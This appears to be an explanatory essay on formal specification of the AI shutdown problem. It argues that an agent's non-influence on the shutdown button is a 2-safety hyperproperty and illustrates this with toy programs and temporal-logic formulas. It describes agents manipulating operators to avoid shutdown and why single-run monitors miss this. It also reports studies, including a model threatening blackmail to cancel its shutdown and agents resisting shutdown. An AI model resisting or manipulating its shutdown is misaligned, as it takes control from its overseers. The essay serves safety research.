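# Why not influencing the shutdown button is a hyperproperty and not a trace property

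## The shutdown button and how programs are specified

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that its operators can reliably switch off. An agent here is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and the shutdown button stands for any device a human uses to tell it to stop. The problem contains two requirements that people often treat as one. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, and it should leave the decision to press it to the human, so it should neither disable the button nor talk the human out of using it.

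An inspector can check the stopping requirement on one run at a time by finding the press in the run's record and seeing whether the agent stopped. Computer scientists call this requirement a trace property because it applies to each run taken alone. Influence on the press is harder to find in such a record, which shows what the operator did but not what the operator would have done if the agent had acted differently. Non-influence on the button is a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of possible runs that may depend on how they relate to one another. The term "hyperproperty" comes from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009), a work on computer security.

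### The three-step model

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the shutdown problem its standard form. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they chose shutdown as a small test case because it is the bluntest correction. They did not expect anyone to install their button on a real machine. They pointed out that making a simple program halt when the button is pressed is easy. It is harder with an agent capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling its shutdown code, blocking access to the button, manipulating the programmers, or building further agents that have no button.

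Their model has three steps. First, the agent takes an action. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent chooses from a set of final actions, some of which count as shutting down. For each first action, the model gives the probability that the programmers will press the button. It includes nothing else about the programmers, such as what they see, believe or want when they decide.

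The agent maximises expected utility. A utility function attaches a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The programmers start with two such functions. One, written U<sub>N</sub>, is their first attempt at describing the agent's ordinary goals, and it may contain mistakes. The other, U<sub>S</sub>, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets at least five desiderata:

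1. After a press, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U favours building sub-agents and successors only so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

Desideratum 1 concerns the final action, taken after the programmers have decided, while Desiderata 2 and 3 concern the first action, taken before they decide. All three are stated in terms of incentives, but each has a counterpart in behaviour, which a program specification can describe.

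*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) condenses the list to three parts: the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) drops the ban on causing a press. Thorstad does not assume that an agent does wrong by encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. He also covers shutdown requests in general, whether or not they come through a button. The versions differ on causing a press, but they all treat stopping on request and not preventing the request as separate requirements.

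### An agent that always halts and still manipulates

Soares and colleagues prove that an agent can meet desideratum 1 and violate desideratum 2. Numbers make the argument easy to follow. Suppose the agent has two possible first actions. The default action is worth 10 if no press follows, and the chance of a press after it is 0.4. The manipulative action takes some effort, so it is worth only 9 if no press follows, but it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Shutting down after a press is worth 0, and carrying on after a press is worth less than 0. The agent therefore always halts when someone presses the button. Its expected utilities are:

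- default action: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- manipulative action: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

The agent manipulates whether the button is pressed. It gives up one unit of value in the runs without a press to make those runs more common. In the one run out of ten where the button is still pressed, it shuts down as it should.

The obvious remedy is to make shutdown worth more. Write c for its value. The two actions break even when 6 + 0.4c = 8.1 + 0.1c, which gives c = 7. Below 7 the agent prefers to manipulate, and above 7 it prefers the default. Soares and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 1, with the threshold

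ζ = v(manipulative) − (1/δ) × p(no press after default) × χ.

Here v(manipulative) is the value of the manipulative action without a press (9), χ is how much lower that value is than the default's (1), and δ is how much the manipulation raises the chance of escaping a press (0.3). The formula gives 9 − (1/0.3) × 0.6 × 1 = 7, as before.

Setting c too high creates the opposite fault, the subject of their Theorem 2. In the example, a third action could also be worth 9 without a press but raise the chance of a press to 0.9. Its expected utility is 0.9 + 0.9c, which exceeds the default's once c passes 10.2. The agent then tries to get itself switched off. If it cannot reach the button, it may do deliberate harm so that the programmers will press it. A value of c between 7 and 10.2 avoids both faults in this example. Soares and colleagues suggest setting c equal to the most the agent could obtain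 without a press, here 10. The acceptable range narrows as interference sacrifices less utility. If both interfering actions lose 0.1 instead of 1, it runs only from 9.7 to 10.02.

The theorems concern actions that fit a certain numerical pattern, but this pattern does not define manipulation. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new sub-agent corrigible, which reassures its programmers. This action fits Theorem 1 because the extra effort is a drawback and the reassurance lowers the chance of a press, yet nobody would call it manipulative. The figures 9 and 0.1 could equally describe a lie, a locked door or an honest reassurance. There are also manipulative actions that do not fit the pattern.

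A more elaborate way of combining the two functions, called utility indifference, adds a correction so that the agent always expects the same utility with a press as without one. An agent built this way halts on a press and will not give up any utility merely to make a press more or less likely. But it may still arrange for the button to be pressed after an unfavorable outcome. Suppose the agent is waiting for a coin toss that is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The correction makes the agent rank its actions by their expected utility in the runs without a press, and once the arm exists, those are exactly the runs with heads. Building the arm therefore scores 10, so the agent builds it. The agent would still halt on every press, including those it had arranged.

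One recent test of AI systems measures only whether they stop on request. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request into recorded sessions of AI agents working on software tasks, then recorded whether the model under test stopped. The models could verify the request's signature. Over 63,000 trials on seven models, the rate of non-compliance reached 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set. The request had already arrived in each trial, so a model that could talk its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues themselves say. Other experiments do look at whether models try to prevent a shutdown. In one that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor's affair and threatened to reveal it unless the supervisor cancelled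 a planned shutdown.

### States, traces and invariants

Stating the two requirements exactly takes a few terms from the theory of program correctness. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduces them with Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. The program keeps two variables, x and y. As long as they differ, it subtracts the smaller from the larger, and it stops when they are equal.

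A *state* is an assignment of a value to every variable, a snapshot of the program at one moment. A *trace* is the record of one run as a sequence of states. For the numbers 12 and 16, Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, gives the trace

(12, 16) → (12, 4) → (8, 4) → (4, 4),

and the answer is 4. By a convention that goes back at least to Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), a run that has finished repeats its last state for ever. All traces are then infinitely long, and definitions need no separate clause for programs that stop.

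A *specification* states what a program should do, separately from the code that does it. For many purposes it can be a set of acceptable traces. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. The acceptable traces are those in which no network write follows a file read. A system obeys the rule when all of its traces are acceptable, which is written T ⊆ P, where T is the set of the system's traces and P is the set of acceptable traces. A requirement of this form is a *trace property*, and a single unacceptable trace is enough to violate it.

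The *system* is the set of all traces that a program and its surroundings, the *environment*, can produce together. The description has to include the environment because no program works in every environment. Lamport remarks that even Euclid's algorithm gives wrong answers if the operating system may alter x and y while it runs. Anyone who calls a program correct is therefore relying on assumptions about what the environment can do, and should write them down.

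With a shutdown button, the environment includes a person. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes this person in its own version of the three-step model, in which the agent acts, the human gives or withholds an instruction, the agent decides whether to obey, and the shutdown then succeeds or fails. Its running example is a chatbot that profits from long conversations. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it can ignore the request and open a new window. The paper then defines shutdown instructability, a property of the agent and human together, so an agent can have it with one person and lack it with another. Any claim about influence on the button also depends on both. The code alone does not determine how a message will affect whether the operator presses the button, since that depends on who reads it, so the system has to include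 how the operator decides.

An *invariant* is a formula that is true in every state the system can reach. In Euclid's algorithm, the invariant is that the largest common divisor of x and y equals that of the two starting numbers. One can prove an invariant without examining every run. *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance* (Lamport, 2018) describes the usual method, which is to find a formula that holds in every initial state, show that each possible step preserves it, and show that it implies the desired invariant. In Euclid's algorithm, the formula holds at the start because x and y are the starting numbers. Each step preserves it because subtracting the smaller number from the larger leaves the pair's common divisors unchanged. The formula therefore holds in the last state, where x and y are equal, so their value is the largest common divisor of the starting numbers.

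### Two programs and two operators

A small example is enough to tell the two requirements apart. An agent runs a piece of equipment and knows whether conditions are normal or faulty. It sends the operator a report of "calm" or "alarm", or sends nothing. The operator then decides whether to press the button, and the agent either halts or carries on.

There are two kinds of operator. Both press the button after "alarm" but not after "calm", and they differ only in how they respond to silence. A careful operator inspects the equipment and presses the button if there is a fault, while a trusting operator does not press it.

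There are also two programs, Candid and Soother. Candid sends "alarm" when there is a fault and "calm" when there is none. Soother always sends "calm". Both halt if the operator presses the button and keep running otherwise. Each program follows a fixed rule, so we can write down everything it can do. Neither calculates utilities or has any preference about being switched off.

A state in this example records how many steps have passed, the condition of the equipment, the report so far, whether the button is pressed, and whether the program is running or halted. If the equipment has a fault, Candid's trace begins with no report, the button unpressed and the program running. After step 1 the report is "alarm". After step 2 the button is pressed. After step 3 the program has halted, and this state repeats forever. The table gives all four traces in shortened form.

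| Program | Condition | Report | Button | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | normal | "calm" | unpressed | carries on |
| Candid | fault | "alarm" | pressed | halts |
| Soother | normal | "calm" | unpressed | carries on |
| Soother | fault | "calm" | unpressed | carries on |

Candid and its operator form a system with two traces, as do Soother and its operator. The table is the same whichever of the two operators is on duty, because they behave differently only after silence and neither program is ever silent. A third operator could change the table without any change to the code. An operator who distrusted every report and always inspected the equipment would press the button during Soother's fault, and Soother would halt.

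The example fits the three-step model, with the report as the first action. If faults turn up in four runs out of ten, Candid's operator presses with probability 0.4, the same as for the default action in the worked numbers, and Soother's operator never presses. The example adds the rule that produces those probabilities. It also raises the problem of causing a press, on which Thorstad and the earlier formulations differ. Candid's alarm leads the operator to press, so a strict ban on causing a press would count against Candid, although most people would want a faulty machine to give that report.

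Operators commonly have to rely on an agent's reports, even when they are rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which the human and the AI want the same outcome but each may know things the other does not. It finds that even an AI assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown when both play optimally. Letting the two communicate in a limited way can make the AI defer to the human less. Candid and Soother are much simpler than the agents in that game, but they share its central feature, that the person at the button has less information than the program.

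Lamport's method shows that both programs meet the stopping requirement by proving that the formula "if three steps have passed and the button is pressed, the program has halted" is an invariant of both. The formula holds in every initial state and after steps 1 and 2, because fewer than three steps have passed. Step 3 preserves it because both programs halt if the button is pressed, and that step does not change the button. Nothing changes after step 3, so the formula continues to hold.

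The proof uses only the rule for the last step, so the same proof works if we replace the operator or rewrite the rule for sending reports. It also covers Soother's run under a fault, where the equipment is broken, the report is "calm", and the program never has to halt because the operator never presses the button.

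## One run can show a failure to halt but not influence on the button

### Halting as a formula about one run

Candid and Soother finish within three steps, so a formula about the state after step 3 was enough to describe how they stop. A machine that runs for months needs a formula that refers to time, since someone may press its button at any moment. Computer scientists usually write such formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds to ordinary logic a few operators about the later states of a trace. G φ means that φ holds now and in every later state, F φ that it holds now or in some later state, and X φ that it holds in the next state. Let *press* be true in the states where the button is down and *halted* in the states where the program has stopped. The stopping requirement then has two versions:

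- with a deadline of one step: G (press → X halted)
- with no deadline: G (press → F halted)

A longer deadline only makes the formula longer. For "within two steps", X halted becomes X halted ∨ X X halted. The survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) gives the version without a deadline as its example of an LTL formula, with a and b in place of press and halted.

The deadline makes the requirement a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider adopt Alpern and Schneider's two conditions for the "bad thing" in a safety property: an observer can detect it in finite time, and nothing later can undo it. A state with the button down, followed by a state in which the program is still running, meets both conditions. A log that ends there is enough to prove the violation, even if the program halts a minute later.

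A finite log can never show that a program violated the version without a deadline. If the operator pressed the button yesterday and the program is still running, it may still halt tomorrow, and the whole trace would then satisfy the formula. Requirements of this kind are called liveness properties. They require something good to happen eventually, and no finite history rules it out. "Eventually halts" is still a trace property, because each infinite trace, taken alone, either contains a halt after every press or does not. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes the difference between the two versions to the passage of time. Time always reaches the deadline, so an observer who waits until then will see whether the program missed it.

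Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), makes the same distinction for access to shared resources. "Nobody is locked out forever" is not a safety property, but it becomes one when the rule sets a maximum waiting time. A shutdown button should have a deadline too, since a program that must halt "eventually" may finish a ten-year plan first. A deadline also makes the rule easier to enforce. Schneider studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, and shows that they can enforce only safety properties. Terminating the program also satisfies the stopping rule, so a watchdog circuit can enforce it by cutting the power when the deadline arrives.

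Both formulas constrain what follows a press. In a trace where nobody presses the button, *press* is false in every state, so both formulas are true whatever the program does. Soother's run during a fault satisfies them in this way. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) acknowledges a related gap in its own definition, which counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it steers itself into a shutdown state. This allows the agent to influence the decision inappropriately as long as it shuts down later. According to the paper, shutdown instructability, which Carey and Everitt define for an agent and a human together, removes this problem.

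### Sets of traces and sets of systems

Clarkson and Schneider define the two kinds of requirement precisely. A trace property P, such as the rule about network writes, is a set of traces, and a system T satisfies it when T ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of traces, and T satisfies it when T ∈ H.

*Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) uses the same two definitions: a system satisfies a trace property if its set of traces is a subset of the property, and it satisfies a hyperproperty if that set is a member. A hyperproperty can be thought of as a list of permitted systems, each a whole set of traces, so a trace may be acceptable in one set and unacceptable in another.

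Clarkson and Schneider give an example unrelated to secrecy, a service contract that requires a mean response time of at most one second. If the mean is taken within each run, this is a trace property, and one slow run breaks the contract. If the mean is taken over all runs, a slow run is acceptable as long as the others are fast enough, and the requirement is a hyperproperty but not a trace property.

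For every trace property P, there is a hyperproperty that permits the same systems. Clarkson and Schneider call it the *lift* of P, written [P]. It is the set of all subsets of P, so a system belongs to [P] exactly when all of its traces belong to P. Non-influence is therefore a trace property if there is some set P of traces whose subsets are exactly the systems without influence.

Four traces are enough to illustrate a lift. The first three come from the table of Candid's and Soother's runs, and the fourth comes from a program that ignores its button.

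| Trace | Condition | Report | Button | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | normal | "calm" | unpressed | carries on |
| a | fault | "alarm" | pressed | halts |
| c | fault | "calm" | unpressed | carries on |
| d | fault | "alarm" | pressed | carries on |

Among these, the stopping rule accepts n, a and c. Its lift contains the eight subsets of {n, a, c}, including Candid's system {n, a}, Soother's system {n, c}, and the empty set, which does not describe any real system. The lift contains no set that includes d.

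### Noninterference, from secrets to the button

The concept needed for the button is noninterference, which comes from research on keeping secrets. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 to specify what a secure computer must guarantee, without specifying how. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) defines one party as noninterfering with another if none of the first party's actions can influence what the second later sees.

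Formally, suppose a computer receives a sequence α of commands from several users. For a given user v, the function purge(α, v) deletes from α every command by someone who must not interfere with v. The computer is secure if, for every α and every v, any command v could issue next produces the same output after α as after purge(α, v). Say an officer with access to secrets must not interfere with a clerk without access. The officer issues commands h₁ and h₂, the clerk issues l₁ and l₂, and the computer receives them in the order h₁, l₁, h₂, l₂. The purged sequence for the clerk is l₁, l₂. If any command the clerk could issue next produces different output after the full sequence than after the purged one, the officer has interfered.

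Noninterference requires more than locking the secret files. *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, an introduction for programmers, gives an example from Facebook. Alice hides her list of friends, but a page that shows what she and Eve have in common lists Bob as a mutual friend. A stranger who reads that page learns that Bob is on Alice's list without opening the list. This violates noninterference even though the access rule held.

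In the shutdown problem, the agent replaces the officer as the source, and the button replaces the clerk as the observer. The only observation is whether the button is down. *Button noninterference* means that, under the same outside conditions, the agent's acts make no difference to whether someone presses the button.

The operator may read and learn from every report, as long as the reports don't change whether the operator presses the button, so the aim is no longer secrecy. The agent's acts can affect the button through the operator, and whether they do depends on how the operator decides. The operator who always inspects the equipment presses during every fault and at no other time, so the reports make no difference. The careful operator and the trusting operator would each press during a fault if the agent reported "alarm", but not if it reported "calm".

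Button noninterference also differs from the wording of the shutdown problem. Thornley's condition is that the agent does not *try* to prevent or cause a press, and Thorstad keeps the word "try" for preventing one. Trying depends on the agent's aims, but a specification of behaviour can only capture the difference its acts make. An agent that tries to talk its operator out of a press and fails every time breaks their conditions but satisfies button noninterference. An agent that changes the operator's mind by accident meets their conditions but violates button noninterference.

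### Button noninterference in HyperLTL

An LTL formula describes one trace, so it cannot compare two traces. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced HyperLTL in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* to allow such comparisons. HyperLTL keeps the operators of LTL and adds quantifiers over traces. ∀π means "for every trace π of the system" and ∃π means "for some trace π". A subscript shows which trace a fact belongs to, so press<sub>π</sub> is true when the button is down in π.

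If the outside conditions are settled at the start, as in the example of the faulty equipment, button noninterference is

∀π. ∀π′. (fault<sub>π</sub> ↔ fault<sub>π′</sub>) → G (press<sub>π</sub> ↔ press<sub>π′</sub>).

The formula requires that if the equipment starts in the same condition in any two traces of the system, then at every moment the button is down in both or in neither. The agent's report does not appear in the formula, so the button must match even if the agent sends different reports in the two traces. The formula has the same shape as a formula that Finkbeiner gives for observational determinism. That property is related to noninterference and requires that runs with the same public input show the same public output. Here the equipment's condition corresponds to the public input and the button to the public output.

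A system that contains both traces a and c violates the formula. Both traces start with a fault, but after step 2 the button is down in a and up in c. Traces n and a together cause no violation, because n starts in a normal condition and a starts with a fault. The formula allows the press to depend on the state of the equipment, which is the purpose of the button. If the agent's program and the operator both follow fixed rules, the system has one trace for each condition and satisfies the formula trivially. The formula is therefore informative only about a set that includes runs in which the agent acted differently. For this example, the relevant system is one whose agent may send either report during a fault.

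The formula treats preventing a press and causing one alike. Comparing runs a and c, one can equally well conclude that "calm" prevented a press or that "alarm" caused one. To tell prevention from causation, one must decide which of the two runs is the standard. Because the formula covers both, it corresponds to Thornley's condition and is stricter than Thorstad's, which covers only prevention. Thorstad also limits his condition to specified circumstances C, which can easily be added to the formula by requiring that C hold in both traces before the comparison applies.

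Conditions on a real machine change over time, and the obvious way to extend the formula goes wrong. Suppose it required that *if* two traces agree on the condition forever, *then* they agree on the button forever. Two runs might share the same fault all week, with a press on Wednesday in only one of them. If a fuse then blew on Sunday in the other, the two runs would no longer agree on the condition forever, and the formula would excuse the difference on Wednesday. Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2020), in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, use a better pattern, which they call reactive noninterference. Applied to the button it is

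∀π. ∀π′. ¬(fault<sub>π</sub> ↔ fault<sub>π′</sub>) R (press<sub>π</sub> ↔ press<sub>π′</sub>).

The operator R, called "release", is defined so that φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first state where φ holds, or forever if φ never holds. The two traces must therefore agree on the button until they have differed in their conditions, so a difference in conditions on Sunday no longer permits a difference in the button on Wednesday.

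### Two finite logs are enough to refute it

A violation of button noninterference always shows up in two finite logs. To state this exactly, Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea of a safety property from one trace to several. A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if, whenever a system T violates it, there is a set M of at most k finite traces such that

1. each trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T, and
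2. every system that contains a continuation of each trace in M also violates the hyperproperty.

The evidence of a violation is one finite trace when k = 1, which is the ordinary notion of a safety property, and a pair of finite traces when k = 2.

Button noninterference is 2-safety because two finite trace prefixes are enough to establish any violation. Suppose a system T violates the formula for conditions settled at the start. Then T contains two traces that begin in the same condition and differ on the button at some position j. Let M consist of these two traces, each cut off just after j. Any system that contains continuations of both prefixes also has two traces with the same starting condition and a different button at j, so it violates the formula whatever the equipment, the agent or the operator does afterwards. In the example, M holds the first three states of a and of c. For reactive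 noninterference, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the corresponding pairs as two traces that have the same inputs up to some position and differ in their output there.

This depends on both quantifiers being universal. Goguen and Meseguer's definition suggests a different formula, in which every run has a partner where the source does nothing. Clarkson and colleagues write down a relative of it called noninference, and for the button it becomes

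∀π. ∃π′. G (silent<sub>π′</sub> ∧ (fault<sub>π</sub> ↔ fault<sub>π′</sub>) ∧ (press<sub>π</sub> ↔ press<sub>π′</sub>)).

Noninference requires that for every run there is another run in which the agent sends nothing, the equipment is in the same condition and the button does the same. No finite collection of logs can refute this, because if an inspector has a run with a press and no silent run to match it, the matching run may exist but not have been seen yet. Clarkson and colleagues therefore class noninference as a liveness hyperproperty. If the formula instead has two universal quantifiers, the right pair of logs is enough to refute it.

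### Why no trace property is equivalent

A guessing game in Matt Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Information Flow* shows that a single run may not reveal whether one variable influences another. The game has three programs with two variables, x and y, which can each be 0 or 1, and y starts at 0. The first program sets y to the opposite of x. The second always sets x to 0 and y to 1, and the third always sets x to 1 and y to 0. x influences y only in the first program. You choose a starting value for x, an opponent secretly runs one of the programs on it, and you see the resulting trace. If you chose 0, the first two programs produce the same trace, so an opponent who picks between them at random leaves you with an even chance of guessing correctly. If you can instead see one run from x = 0 and another from x = 1, you can always tell whether x influences y.

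The same game works with two possible operators. Suppose an inspector receives trace c, in which there was a fault, the report was "calm" and nobody pressed the button. The operator may have been the trusting one, who would have pressed the button after an alarm, or one who never presses it, in which case the report made no difference. Both operators produce trace c, state for state. A second trace, from a run with the same operator and fault but an alarm, would show which operator it was.

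The inspector might hope that a cleverer test of a single log would do better. The following proof rules that out for every possible test. Any trace property that holds for two systems also holds for their union, because if all the traces of each system are acceptable, so are all the traces of both together. In symbols, T₁ ⊆ P and T₂ ⊆ P imply T₁ ∪ T₂ ⊆ P. Now take two systems with one trace each:

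- {c}: fault, "calm", no press
- {a}: fault, "alarm", press

The sets {a} and {c} each satisfy button noninterference, because each has only one trace, which agrees with itself. Their union {a, c} does not, because its two traces have the same fault but differ on the button. Button noninterference is therefore not a trace property.

The argument doesn't depend on these two traces. Every system with a single trace satisfies the formula, so an equivalent trace property would have to accept every trace, and would then accept every system. Counting the sets formed by the four traces in the table confirms this. There are sixteen, and the formula rejects the six that contain c and at least one of a and d, which leaves ten. The number of sets in a lift is always a power of two, because a lift consists of all the subsets of some set, so no choice of acceptable traces yields these ten.

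Specification languages built on single traces have the same limit. TLA+ describes which sequences of states are valid behaviours of a system, so, as *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* points out, it cannot directly express a comparison between behaviours. Programmers work around this with self-composition, which puts two copies of the system into one specification.

### Recording the answers the operator did not give

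In the proof, a state contained only the condition of the equipment, the report, the button and the status of the program. Someone could object that a state may contain more. We could add three entries to every state, recording whether the operator would press the button after "calm", after "alarm" and after silence, given the equipment's present condition. For the trusting operator during a fault, the entries are no, yes and no. Non-influence then requires the three entries to be equal in every state. A single trace of Soother during a fault violates this requirement, so with these states non-influence is a trace property, and even a safety property.

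The objection is mathematically correct. Clarkson and Schneider leave the set of states open and remark that rich enough states can encode other ways of describing a system. A requirement in plain English therefore becomes a trace property or a hyperproperty only once someone decides what a state contains. But the same encoding works for every hyperproperty, so it shows little about influence in particular. If each state contained the system's complete set of traces, any hyperproperty would become a condition on the first state of a single trace. The distinction between trace properties and hyperproperties is useful only when states are limited to what a record of one run can contain.

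A run does not show how the operator would have answered a different report. If Soother sends "calm" during a fault and the operator does not press, the log settles the entry for "calm" but not the entry for "alarm". Someone has to fill in that entry from a model of the operator or from other runs where the report was different. An entry of "press" is accurate only if the operator presses in every run with the same condition and an alarm, which is again a requirement on pairs of traces. The comparison between runs is therefore still needed, but to check the record instead of to state the specification. Asking the operators what they would have done does not avoid it, because their answers are predictions about runs that never took place, and they may be wrong.

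The richer states are still useful when someone has written down a rule for how the operator decides. The entries then follow from the rule, and a proof can treat them like any other variable. Soares and colleagues use a model of this kind. It assigns a probability of a press to every first action, including those the agent will never choose, so one can read off an action's influence without running anything, though the result can be no more accurate than those probabilities.

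### Rules that one run can settle

An engineer might accept the proof and still prefer a rule that can be checked against a single log. Such rules are easy to apply and often worth having, but they are not equivalent to button noninterference, and each fails in a different way.

One candidate is that the agent never writes to the button line, the wire or memory cell that carries the button's signal. This is an access control rule, and Clarkson and Schneider show that access control is a safety property. The rule excludes an agent that resets the button electronically. But Soother obeys it in every run, because it influences the button through the operator without writing to the line. Rushby makes a similar complaint about access rules in general, that they are easy to satisfy to the letter while defeating their purpose. The rule can also exclude a harmless agent. Suppose the memory cell needs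 refreshing, and the agent copies its present value back into it every second. The agent then breaks the rule each time without changing any press.

Another candidate is that the agent reports every fault. One run can show that Soother violates this rule, and Candid satisfies it. But so does a program that sends "alarm" during every fault and, when conditions are normal, sends "calm" on some runs and "alarm" on others. With either the careful or the trusting operator, this program's false alarms cause presses that would not have happened after "calm", so it violates button noninterference. An agent can also break the rule without influencing the button. The operator who always inspects the equipment presses during every fault, even if the agent sometimes sends "calm" during one.

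A strict enough rule does guarantee non-influence. One such rule forbids the agent to send the operator anything or to touch the button line. If the agent has no other way to affect either, and the operator follows a fixed rule, then two runs with the same condition and no report must end with the same decision. The restriction on the agent therefore implies button noninterference, but it also forbids Candid's alarm and any report that the operator would have ignored. Schneider observes that run-time monitors meant to prevent information flow always enforce a policy that implies the absence of a flow but is not equivalent to it. He also warns that a stricter policy is not necessarily better, because the strictest policy permits no runs at all.

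A more refined approach is to track the agent's influence as it spreads through the run. Programmers do this with taint analysis, which marks data from a chosen source, passes the mark on whenever the program copies the data or calculates with it, and raises an alarm if a mark reaches a protected place. Fredrikson explains why this only approximates noninterference. His reasons also apply to the button if we write the operator's rule as a small program, with the report as the source and the button as the protected place.

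- The trusting operator's rule is "if the report is 'alarm', press; otherwise do not press". The rule never copies the report to the button. It only uses the report to choose between two fixed actions, so simple taint analysis finds no flow, although the report decides everything.
- A stricter version marks whatever happens as a result of such a choice. It catches the trusting operator. But take an operator who files "alarm" and "calm" reports in different folders and, in either case, goes on to inspect the equipment and press if there is a fault. If the rule spells out the inspection separately under each kind of report, the analysis marks the button, although the report makes no difference to it.

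To clear the second operator, an analyst would have to check that the other kind of report leads to the same press, which means looking at a run that did not take place.

These errors matter more when the agent can search for them. Soares and colleagues consider adding penalties to an agent's utility function for deceiving its programmers or blocking the shutdown button, but find this approach generally unsatisfactory. An agent that still gains from changing its programmers' beliefs has a reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The same applies to rules about single runs if the agent still gains from avoiding a press. If a rule forbids it from writing to the button line, it has a reason to look for a report that prevents the press just as well. Soares and colleagues add that running such a search seems dangerous in itself, even if the programmers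 expect it to find nothing.

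## Choosing the runs to compare

Candid and Soother both satisfy button noninterference if the formula covers only each program's own runs. With a fixed program and a fixed operator, each condition of the equipment produces only one run, so the formula compares each run with itself. Soother passes even though it reports "calm" during every fault, and a program that jammed the button on every run would pass too.

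The formula can detect influence only if there is a second run with the same fault in which the agent behaves differently. Neither program produces such a run, so whoever applies the formula has to get it from somewhere else. It could come from other actions the agent could have taken, from another program, or from the same program with a different goal. The verdicts on Candid and Soother depend on this choice.

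### Three sources of comparison runs

The widest choice includes every report the agent could send. The table gives the responses of the careful operator, the trusting operator and the operator who always inspects the equipment.

| Condition | Report | Careful | Trusting | Always inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | "calm" | no press | no press | no press |
| normal | "alarm" | press | press | no press |
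| normal | silence | no press | no press | no press |
| fault | "calm" | no press | no press | press |
| fault | "alarm" | press | press | press |
| fault | silence | press | no press | press |

The careful and trusting operators fail because each responds to a fault differently depending on the report. The operator who always inspects passes. The table does not include any program's rule, so Candid, Soother and every other program get the same verdict. This comparison tests the operator and the wiring between the agent and the button.

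The result follows from the original definition of noninterference. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) restate it in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* as requiring that, in a system with secret and public inputs, any two input sequences with the same public part produce the same public output. The definition covers every secret input the officer might type, because it tests the computer and not the officer. In the shutdown problem the agent takes the officer's place, so the same definition tests everything except the agent. Passing is still valuable because it means that no program limited to these reports can influence the button, but failing means only that some program could.

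One can test a program by comparing its runs with those of a reference program, Mute, which never sends a report and halts if the operator presses the button. When Mute is running, the careful operator presses the button during a fault but not in normal conditions. The operator does the same with Candid, so Candid passes. Soother fails because the operator doesn't press the button during a fault. The trusting operator never presses the button when Mute is running. Soother's runs now match Mute's, so it passes, while Candid fails because its alarm leads the operator to press the button.

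A fixed reference also distinguishes preventing a press from causing one. Soother prevents a press by the careful operator, and Candid causes one by the trusting operator. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem forbids only prevention. This corresponds to the weaker requirement that whenever Mute's run has a press, the program's run must have one too. Candid meets this requirement with both operators, while Soother still fails it with the careful operator but not with the trusting one.

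The remaining option is to keep the program and change its goal. Candid and Soother have no goals, so this needs a new program, Partisan, with a hidden setting that is on if Partisan gains by continuing to run. Partisan always sends "calm" when the setting is on and reports as Candid would when it is off. With the setting on, Partisan's runs look exactly like Soother's, so comparing their reports and presses with those of another program cannot tell the two apart. But if we switch the setting off, Partisan sends "alarm" during a fault and the operator presses the button. The press therefore depends on the goal, and Partisan fails with either operator. Soother passes because it sends "calm" whatever it stands to gain.

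| Comparison | Operator | Candid | Soother | Partisan, setting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the program's own runs | either | passes | passes | passes |
| every possible report | either | fails | fails | fails |
| Mute | careful | passes | fails | fails |
| Mute | trusting | fails | passes | passes |
| same program, other goal | either | passes | passes | fails |

Changing the goal comes closest to Thornley's condition that the agent does not *try* to affect the press. It does not catch any program that reassures the operator for another reason, such as a programmer having written the message into it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a related experiment on language-model agents that work in a computer terminal. It measures how often they take steps that would help with almost any goal, such as resisting shutdown or acquiring resources. The clearest effect came from making the task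 impossible without such a step, which raised the adjusted rate by 15.7 percentage points over a matched baseline. The experiment changes what the agent has to gain from these steps, but it does so by altering the task, and it measures the agent's conduct rather than an operator's decision.

### Two programs as one system

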